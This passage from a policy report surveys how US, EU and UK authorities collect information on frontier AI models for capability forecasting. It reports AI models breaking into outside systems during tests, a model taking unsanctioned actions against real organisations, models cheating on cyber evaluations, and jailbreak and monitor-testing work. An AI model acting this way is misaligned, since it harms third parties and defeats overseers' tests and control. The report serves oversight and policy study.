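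Some critics accepted the reports but not their design. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), from a technology think tank, recommended that a model's performance trigger a report instead of its training compute, since performance is a better indicator of danger. That is a fair point for regulating harm, but compute is the better trigger for forecasting because a lab knows how much it plans to use before training starts and learns the model's performance only afterwards. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) describes compute's weaknesses as a trigger. Developers can keep a run just under the threshold, better algorithms get more from the same compute, and a little extra training can change what a model can do. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from another think tank, recommended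 a voluntary channel through which company staff and third parties could report too, which would have given officials some way to find out if a company's report was incomplete.

### What the government is known to have learned

Very little of what companies reported to the Commerce Department is public. By October 2024 they had told the department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and the computing clusters they owned that could train them, according to its *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The announcement gave no figures, not even the number of companies. The bureau had estimated that the reporting threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use, so the government probably learned less about finished models than about training plans and computing clusters, which outside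 forecasters find hardest to see.

Commerce could perhaps have published the companies' total computing power. The Act bars officials from disclosing a company's answers unless the President decides that secrecy would harm the national defence. But a total for a dozen firms need not reveal any one firm's answers, as the p-percent rule for energy statistics shows. The bureau surveys other industries partly to benchmark their performance, so publishing a total would have fitted its usual work.

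The bureau also runs surveys at the request of policy and planning offices in other agencies, including the Pentagon and NASA. A federal foresight unit might therefore have been able to ask it to add questions, such as how long a lab's best model had been in internal use. The labs' answers would not have had the protection that EIA gives under its statistical pledge. The bureau planned to use them to decide whether the government needed to act, so a lab that described a dangerous ability would have risked government action.

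### Testing by agreement

The other channel that the Commerce Department opened under Biden has lasted longer because labs take part voluntarily. In 2024 the department's new AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and by October it had finished its first test of a model before release. Under the Trump administration, the institute has also reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

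The first two agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for any public account of the testing.

CAISI published some of its assessments. In June 2026, days after Trump signed a new order on AI, the administration reportedly told it to stop, De Mooy writes. Congress began asking why in August. This was a loss for foresight units because the assessments were the only federal source on AI capabilities that anyone in any country could use without a clearance.

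### The 2026 order and its unpublished framework

The new order was Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to do two things. The first was to build a classified process for testing how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems, including a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models exceed the threshold after consulting other officials.

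The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model still under development would be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company can also help choose those partners. The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence.

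JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) says the 30 days end at the public release, but in the order they end at the release to partners. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a restricted release two weeks before the general one, and on that pattern the government could see a model about six weeks before the public.

An earlier draft would have given officials 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The article interprets the shorter period and the ban on licensing as a choice to see advanced models without having to approve them. Congressman Don Beyer, who co-chairs the bipartisan AI caucus, criticised the order for letting companies release powerful models as before. According to the Congressional Research Service, the framework could miss something if a major developer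 declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short.

The agencies finished the framework in August, and the White House kept it secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the White House's cyber office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

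It remains unclear how voluntary the system is in practice. During the eight weeks officials spent drafting the framework, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. De Mooy thinks labs cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. A lab that has watched a rival lose its main product for nearly three weeks may still hand over a model for testing, since refusing looks bad, but it has less reason to mention early signs of a worrying ability.

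### Who directs the testers

CAISI has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November. It has also had trouble keeping a director. A new one lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Since then the head of its parent institute has also been CAISI's acting director.

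Control of CAISI has meanwhile moved towards the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying another outlet's story, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would work under Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, both of whom the Commerce Secretary had invited six months earlier to help manage CAISI. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

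Critics told the agency they feared that officials might soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that closeness to the President could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. A foresight unit would benefit if a stronger CAISI tested more models, but it would have to treat public statements about the results with more caution, because the office approving them would also be promoting American AI. EIA's legal independence protects its forecasts from this kind of pressure, but CAISI's informal reporting line gives it no similar protection.

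### The argument over secrecy

The government has legitimate reasons for keeping the tests classified. A company that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them, or to stay just under the threshold. Criminals could use published results to choose which model to steal or misuse. The order also aims to protect American intellectual property from adversaries, and it requires safeguards against leaks and insider threats for any model a company lends. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting details of many labs' models in federal systems makes those systems a target.

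De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay secret, but she objects that the government has hidden the rules along with the tests. Under export controls, the government has long published the threshold, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies know whether their products are covered, while classifying its methods of assessment. She wants the government to disclose at least how many models it reviews each year, how long each review takes and how it ends.

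A proposal published in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) argues that nobody outside the NSA can catch its mistakes, because the agency helps write the tests and its director decides which models meet the threshold. Developers also cannot check that the NSA treats them all alike, which gives them less reason to volunteer. The proposal would have federally funded research centres run the tests, at a cost of $30 million to $75 million in the first year, and leave the final decision to the NSA. Whitford (2026), in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, reported that technology companies and policy groups were concerned about the government's lack of transparency, and expected those concerns to last because civilian and intelligence agencies did not appear to be coordinating. According to Tucker (2026),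 in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc".

The reasons for secrecy apply to the test questions and detailed results, but not to De Mooy's yearly count, which would help forecasters even if no scores were published. If the threshold stayed fixed and the government published the date each model crossed it, anyone could see how long the second and third labs took to catch up with the first, and whether the gaps were shrinking. The government could withhold the labs' names and publish the dates a few months late.

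### Paying the labs to forecast

The Pentagon has tried the more direct approach of buying forecasts from the labs. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, mainly to build prototypes of AI tools for the armed forces. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

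The companies also promised briefings on how their frontier models perform, on likely future uses, and on "projections of future trends in frontier AI maturation". They were to provide "risk forecasting" and take part in tabletop exercises, in which officials and company staff act out a crisis. According to the contracts, frontier labs have a clear view of the next wave of developments and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". This is the federal arrangement closest to the work of a foresight unit.

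Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products was a conflict of interest. She said the labs' risk forecasts so far had little evidence behind them and favoured dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She would rely on independent assessment instead.

A company selling AI to the armed forces has a conflict of interest, because it gains if its customer believes that models will soon be much more powerful or that an adversary is close behind. But independent assessors do not know the labs' plans unless the labs share them. The Pentagon could correct for the labs' optimism, as researchers did for Norway's oil companies, if it asked each lab for dated predictions with probabilities, such as the chance that by a given month a model would complete a week's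 programming work unaided. Its four sellers would all benefit from a large military budget for AI, but they compete with one another, so an official could also ask each lab why its forecast differed from the others'.

The Pentagon has not disclosed whether it does any of this. As the project grew, the government added new items to the contracts and blacked out their descriptions, citing military and commercial secrecy.

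A channel that comes with a sales contract can also close for reasons unrelated to forecasting. Anthropic refused to put its models on classified networks without a ban on using them for domestic spying and autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Defense Secretary declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred its services from government use. A federal judge overturned that decision in August. A foresight unit that depended on Anthropic's briefings would have been without them for much of those five months, in a year when Anthropic's internal models were improving quickly.

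### Weeks of notice

To compare the two federal systems, suppose a lab plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, starting on 1 October 2027. It improves and tests the model over the winter, gives it to trusted partners on 1 April 2028 and releases it to the public two weeks later.

| | Quarterly reports proposed in 2024 | Voluntary framework of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government first hears of the model | 15 April 2027 | 2 March 2028 |
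| Notice before public release | 12 months | About six weeks |
| What officials learn | Planned training, security, later the red-team results | Measured skill at attacking and defending computers |
| If the lab never releases the model | The same notice of training | Nothing, unless the lab volunteers it |

Testing lets officials measure a model themselves instead of trusting the lab's figures, but the results come late. If time horizons double every seven months, a forecaster with 30 days of early access sees a time horizon about 10% longer than the public record shows. A month's notice helps an agency that has to patch its software before a new model is released, but it makes almost no difference to a scenario for 2030, or even to a forecast for next year.

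The last row of the table matters more as labs keep more of their best work internal. The 2026 framework ties access to a planned release, so a model without one, like Anthropic's "Model 2", has no date from which to count back 30 days. The tests also cover only cyber skills, not how far a model speeds up AI research, the question that most divides the fast scenarios from the slow ones.

Even good results may never reach the people who write scenarios. The order allows officials to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it does not mention planners in other departments. A cleared American forecaster could ask to see the assessments but could not cite them in a public scenario, so readers would have to take the conclusion on trust. Foreign units have even less access, and American officials have asked labs to delay British testers' access to new models.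 Even one unclassified sentence from CAISI, giving the month in which it first tested a model that could do a certain task, would help a British or OECD team more than classified files would.

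## Reporting laws for AI developers in the US states and the European Union

Federal testers in the United States see a model only if a lab offers it. California and the European Union require developers to report, and fine those that don't. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers tell the state in confidence about risks from the models they use internally. No federal rule has required similar reports since President Trump revoked the 2023 reporting order. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify officials of their largest models, often before training ends. Legislators wrote both laws to prevent disasters, so the reports cover danger much more than the speed of progress.

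### What California collects

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the private reporting duties fall only on "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. That threshold covers OpenAI and Anthropic but would exclude a start-up that spent billions of investors' dollars on training and kept the model for its own research, even though outsiders would know least about such a company.

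A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. The Act does not specify what a summary must contain, and a developer that made no assessment in a given quarter would have nothing to summarise. The developer must also publish a framework describing how it manages the risks of internal use, and can be fined for breaking it. It therefore cannot avoid assessments indefinitely, but it largely decides when they happen.

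Catastrophic risk is narrowly defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The definition does not cover faster AI research in itself.

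Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures somebody. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk.

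This definition may leave out the best-known incidents of 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and how an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Nobody was hurt, so California would probably have had no right to a report unless the models had also deceived their developers in the way the Act describes.

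The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each missing report or materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A statement made reasonably and in good faith is not an offence. One million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit probably deters developers more than the fine. The Act also protects staff who assess or manage these risks if they report evidence of a serious danger or a breach of the Act to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. This gives the state some chance of catching a false summary. The Act does not protect an employee who only tells a forecaster that the next model is much better.

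### What California will publish

California's public-records law exempts internal-use summaries, incident reports and employees' reports. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must write a similar report about employees' reports. Neither yearly report has to cover the internal-use summaries, the only regular filings about models that the public cannot see.

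Another provision gives California's Department of Technology a task closer to a foresight unit's work. By the same date, and every year afterwards, the department must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model so that it still describes models at the frontier. To do this well, it needs to know where the frontier is and how fast it is moving. The Act requires it to consider the views of academics, companies and other governments, but gives it no right to read the summaries held by the Office of Emergency Services.

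The yearly review would help avoid a gap like the one for mobile phones in the 1992 telephone rule. But the department can only recommend changes to the law, and the Legislature would have to make them.

### New York, Illinois and a federal bill

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a payments news site. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

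A federal bill could soon make all three laws redundant. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set up a federal reporting system under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws the bill aims to displace. The bill is at an early stage; its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

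Like California's law, the bill would require a summary of risks from internal use every three months, but the Under Secretary would have to agree to any other schedule. Its threshold for a large developer is $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of spending on AI over three years, which would cover some start-ups that California's law does not. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. A loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so the break-ins of 2026 would probably have qualified.

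Two other changes would give officials better evidence. A developer that removes trade secrets from a published report would have to send the Under Secretary the full text, while California only requires the developer to keep it for five years. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". Its staff could see unredacted records and question employees, much as METR's staff can at Anthropic, but with a legal right to do so. They would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. If a model's new capabilities overturned an earlier finding, they would have seven days to submit a new report.

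Officials could still struggle to compare labs, because each organisation applying for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, although the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar problem with a proposed federal framework, whose evaluations, comparable reports and audits depend on methods that do not yet exist.

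The bill would also make labs more guarded in their quarterly summaries, because the department receiving them could stop their research. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. EIA removes that fear by pledging to use the data it collects only for statistical purposes, which a safety regulator cannot do.

### What developers must tell the European Union

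The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could harm people across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Since labs plan their computing in advance, they should usually know before training ends that a model will reach the threshold.

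These developers must also test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They must keep technical documentation, including the training compute, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. European officials can therefore fill one of the largest gaps that Costa found in the public record, at least for models on sale in the EU.

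Most of the detail on EU reporting is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which outside experts drafted. Companies can choose not to sign it and show in other ways that they comply with the law, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

A signatory to the Code must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The report covers the risks the company identified, how it analysed them and what it did about them. It must also describe the model's capabilities and how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. These descriptions are useful evidence about the automation of AI research, although the Code does not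 require companies to measure how much a model sped up the work.

The Code also requires signatories to make what is in effect a capability forecast. Each signatory defines tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do, and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company must explain its assumptions and include the estimate in its safety framework, which the AI Office receives without redactions. The AI Office could check these estimates against later Model Reports, as researchers checked Norwegian oil companies' forecasts against production.

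Each company defines its own tiers, so two companies' forecast dates may refer to different abilities. The tiers concern dangers such as help with biological weapons, and a company could cross one long before or after its models became good at research. A company may also hesitate to predict an early date, because it would then have to show that its safeguards would be ready. The AI Office could make the estimates more useful without waiting for a new law. Company representatives and officials already discuss how to apply the Code in a signatory taskforce. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes its July 2026 meeting. The taskforce could agree on a few common tests and a standard way to state probabilities.

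### The power to demand more

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the Act lets it demand the documents developers must keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each demand must state its legal basis and purpose, so officials could not use one merely to improve a forecast. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the documents are not enough. The office can request access through the company's software interface or to the source code, and can appoint outside experts to help.

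Fines under the EU AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A lab with $20 billion of revenue could be fined up to $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer. These penalties make lying much riskier in the EU than in California.

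The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers since August 2025 and intends to continue them. These dialogues are in effect confidential briefings, but if a company is evasive, officials can now compel answers through a formal demand as a last resort.

The EU AI Office has few staff for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of its staff worked on AI safety in 2026, fewer than the OCC once had at JPMorgan Chase alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

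### The first inquiries and the research exemption

The AI Office used its new powers soon after the break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given it documents, but officials judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin 2026), which relays a Euronews story. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models. They covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models could escape their test environments. The reported topics did not include the pace of AI progress.

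In early December, the Commission was still assessing the two labs' replies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations could open that month or in January, and that officials wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU.

The labs have a strong legal objection because Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers told Euronews that the exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

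The Commission can point out that the exemption does not cover testing in "real world conditions" and that the attacked organisations were real, although the companies had not intended to test on them. It can also cite a recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles. The recital exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights, but under the next sentence, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Judges use recitals to interpret the law, but recitals create no duties, so this one may not be enough to overcome a clear exemption in an article.

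The dispute matters more to forecasters than the break-ins do. If the Commission is right, the AI Office could ask at any time about a model that a lab uses only for its own research, provided the question concerned risk, but if the lawyers are right, it could not demand that information. A company that faced a fine would probably appeal, so settling the dispute could take years.

### Following one unreleased model

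Suppose an American lab with $20 billion of revenue starts training a model on 1 November 2026 and plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations. Its researchers start using the model on 1 March 2027, and the lab plans to release it on 1 June. On 10 April, during a test, the model breaks into another company's computers and takes data, but nobody is hurt. The lab has signed the EU's Code and sends California its summaries at the end of each quarter.

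| Event | California's Office of Emergency Services | EU AI Office | Commerce Department, if the FRONTIER Act were in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November: training starts | Nothing | Notice by 15 November | Nothing |
| 1 March: researchers start using the model | Summary by 31 March, if the lab has assessed the risk | Nothing automatic | Summary by 31 March, if the lab has assessed the risk |
| 10 April: break-in | Probably nothing | Report by 15 April, unless the research exemption applies | Report by 13 April |
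| 1 June: release | Public transparency report | Confidential Model Report | Public transparency report, plus the full text of anything redacted |

New York would also expect a report by 13 April if the break-in met its definition of an incident. Illinois's audits would start too late to affect this model before its release.

The lab notifies the EU first, six and a half months before release, assuming it already intends to sell the model in Europe. The notice must show that the model meets the threshold, so it should include some estimate of training compute. California receives a summary of the lab's risk assessment a month after the researchers start using the model, if the lab assesses the risks promptly. If the lab waits until April, the summary could arrive on 30 June, after the model's public release.

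If the lab decides on 1 May to keep the model for itself, it no longer owes the EU a Model Report, and it could argue that the AI Office has no right to further information. It must still send California summaries for as long as it uses the model and assesses the risks. California's disaster agency therefore has a clearer right than the AI Office to regular information about models kept for internal use, which matter most to a forecast of AI research automation.

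### What the filings would tell a forecaster

Forecasters would still have to guess the rate of progress even with a complete set of these filings. California's summaries do not have to include test scores, training compute, the date staff first used a model, or the model's effect on research. Adding one line with the date of first use would reveal the internal lead, which is three months in the example.

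A truthful summary could also mislead readers who take low risk to mean slow progress. It could report a low risk of catastrophe but omit that the model may have crossed the company's threshold for automated research, as METR thought Anthropic's July models might have.

The filings would be more informative if they could be compared over time. Labs' frameworks contain capability thresholds, and the dates when labs crossed them would show how quickly an ability was spreading, as they would for the federal cyber threshold. California could ask for these dates without learning any test scores, but the current Act does not require labs to provide them, so they would have to do so voluntarily.

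The Legislature wrote in the Act's opening findings that the state needed "to track the frontier of artificial intelligence research", but the Act's reporting duties cover only the dangers of AI.

### Could a foresight unit read them?

California's Act lets the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. That provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. The office must restrict those summaries to staff with a "specific need to know", a test that a forecaster in another agency would find hard to meet. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general request developers' confidential reports, but the bill doesn't give planners a similar option.

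In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and to request only the data they strictly need. Some outsiders can still work on the evidence. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 independent experts who have signed confidentiality declarations, including Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research. The panel can ask the Commission to demand information that the panel needs for its work. On 9 October 2026, it held a special meeting on loss of control, model monitoring and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors. Recursive self-improvement is close to the question dividing GO-Science's scenarios, but the panel's job is to warn and advise the AI Office, and its members cannot use confidential evidence in a public forecast.

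The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, does foresight work and has advised the AI Office on general-purpose models. It could turn companies' estimates into an anonymous range of dates for each kind of ability, if the AI Office agreed that this served the purposes of the Act. Neither the AI Office nor any American office receiving these reports is publicly known to have shared one with a foresight unit.

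Foreign foresight units have the weakest claim to this information. The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality agreement, but GO-Science, the OECD and AISI are not regulators. AISI gets its access to frontier models by asking the labs.

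## The UK AI Security Institute's voluntary access to models

No British law requires labs to give AISI access to their models, but by late 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 frontier systems, some before public release. AISI belongs to the same government as GO-Science's Foresight team, so information about a lab's models can reach scenario writers by a short route. That route depends on permission from the labs and, as Britain learned in September 2026, from the White House.

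### How AISI got in

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models. That November he set up AISI and hosted the first international summit on AI safety, where developers and governments agreed on testing. By February 2024 AISI reported that it had begun testing models before release. Two months later it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release.

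Since then AISI has mostly dealt with companies one at a time. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began working with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards in May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI also give it deep access to their systems. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes this as a voluntary collaboration.

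In return for access, AISI helps the labs find weaknesses in their systems. Its testers pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which are ways past a model's safeguards that work for many kinds of forbidden request. They have found one in every system they have tested, and the companies can then fix the weakness. In 2026 AISI also began stress-testing the monitors that labs use on their own AI systems. A foresight unit has nothing comparable to offer, so it does better to rely on AISI's arrangement with the labs than to seek its own.

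AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to large computers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, so a worrying result can reach the top of government quickly.

### What the testers see

AISI tests how well models attack computer systems, help with chemistry and biology, and carry out long tasks alone, including simplified versions of AI research. It also studies safeguards and effects on society, such as political persuasion. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, testers reach each model through the kind of software interface that customers use. Sometimes they test a model before its release, or with safeguards that differ from the public version's.

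Removing safeguards matters because a model's refusal to write an attack doesn't show whether it could write one. Removing them also makes testing hazardous. In 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in finding protected data on a simulated network, with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of the 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI disclosed this in August and no longer allows internet access by default.

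Labs still withhold a good deal from AISI, even though it has the best access to frontier models of any government body. AISI often cannot fine-tune models, and this further training can bring out abilities that ordinary use does not. It also seems to lack figures for training compute, one of the numbers forecasters most want. When it compared models' persuasiveness with their training compute, it used estimates by the research group Epoch AI for closed models whose true scale was unknown.

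AISI does not state in the report how long it has each model before release, and ministers are selective about disclosing which models it gets. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the early access that Google DeepMind gave it for Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June, however, the government told the House of Lords that AISI had been among "only a handful" of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

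### Turning tests into trends

For its first two years AISI shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, as it explains in AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Trends Report made a selection of them public, covering language models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI built its trends in four steps:

1. Testers normally ran each task ten times on each model and recorded the share of successes.
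2. They averaged these shares over all the tasks of one kind to get the model's score.
3. They placed the score on a chart at the model's release date.
4. They drew a line through the best score so far, which stays flat until a newer model beats it.

For cyber tasks AISI also used METR's method to estimate time horizons at a 50% success rate.

| Measure | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
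| Success on cyber tasks suited to a junior specialist | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Length of cyber task completed half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour (mid-2025) |
| Success on software tasks that take an expert an hour or more | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
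| Expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours (a model released six months later) |

The averages are imprecise. AISI calculates a score's standard error by dividing the standard deviation of success rates across tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. With 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.4 ÷ 5, or 8 percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 45% could easily be noise. A line through the best scores also tends to run slightly high, because models achieve the best scores partly through luck.

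Other errors could instead understate AI progress or capabilities. AISI tested later, possibly better versions of some older models but plotted them at the original release date, which makes early models look too strong and progress too slow. It also acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do. In one experiment, two weeks of work on the software around a model, such as its instructions and tools, raised its score on cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points.

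AISI named no model or company in its charts, but the charts are ordered by release date, so a reader can often match a jump in the results to a launch. The labs risked little from this, because every model in the report was already on sale.

### An eight-month doubling that did not last

AISI warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast, and the government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), made the same point. But a forecaster can make a simple extrapolation from the report's estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. Starting from one hour in mid-2025, that rate gives nearly five hours by the end of 2026.

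The estimate was soon out of date. In May 2026 AISI reported that the horizon had been doubling every few months, that the doubling had sped up, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. If the true doubling time were four months rather than eight, the horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 23 hours instead of five. AISI had described eight months as an upper bound, so using it as a central estimate biased forecasts toward slow progress.

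Some of the apparent speed of AI progress may come from how the tests are run. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent can use during a test changes both its measured ability and the apparent pace of frontier progress. It also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A forecaster comparing two editions of a trend would need to know whether the computing limits and scoring had stayed the same.

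AISI planned to publish the report regularly, but its list of publications had no second edition as of 25 November 2026. It has instead published separate findings on individual models and on topics such as the gap between open-weight and closed systems. These are more current than a yearly report, but readers have to piece together the overall picture themselves.

### How much reached GO-Science

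The only documented links between AISI and GO-Science's June 2026 scenarios are that AISI staff took part in the project and that the evidence annex cites one AISI paper. Since AISI shared results inside government, the GO-Science team could have seen unpublished scores, but no published document shows whether it did.

Any such scores may have had little effect on the main trend, since the annex uses METR's seven-month doubling time for software tasks. AISI had reported a much shorter doubling time for cyber tasks the month before. GO-Science may have finished the annex by then, and it could reasonably have considered cyber skills too narrow to represent AI in general.

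In October Geoffrey Irving, by then AISI's former chief scientist, warned that "superintelligent AI" could emerge within 12 months (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). That is much sooner than in GO-Science's scenarios. Even in Take-Off, AI overtakes experts only in 2029. Irving had seen confidential results, but outsiders cannot tell whether those results explain his warning, because some researchers without such access expect the same. A dated probability from AISI's current staff, with their reasons, would be far more useful to a scenario team than a remark to a newspaper.

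AISI could also supply a minimum figure for how long labs have models before releasing them, without any new information from the labs. It knows when it first received each model and when the lab released it, and the lab must have had the model for at least the time between those dates. A yearly average across all labs would reveal little about any one of them, although AISI might need their consent to publish it.

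### The White House steps in

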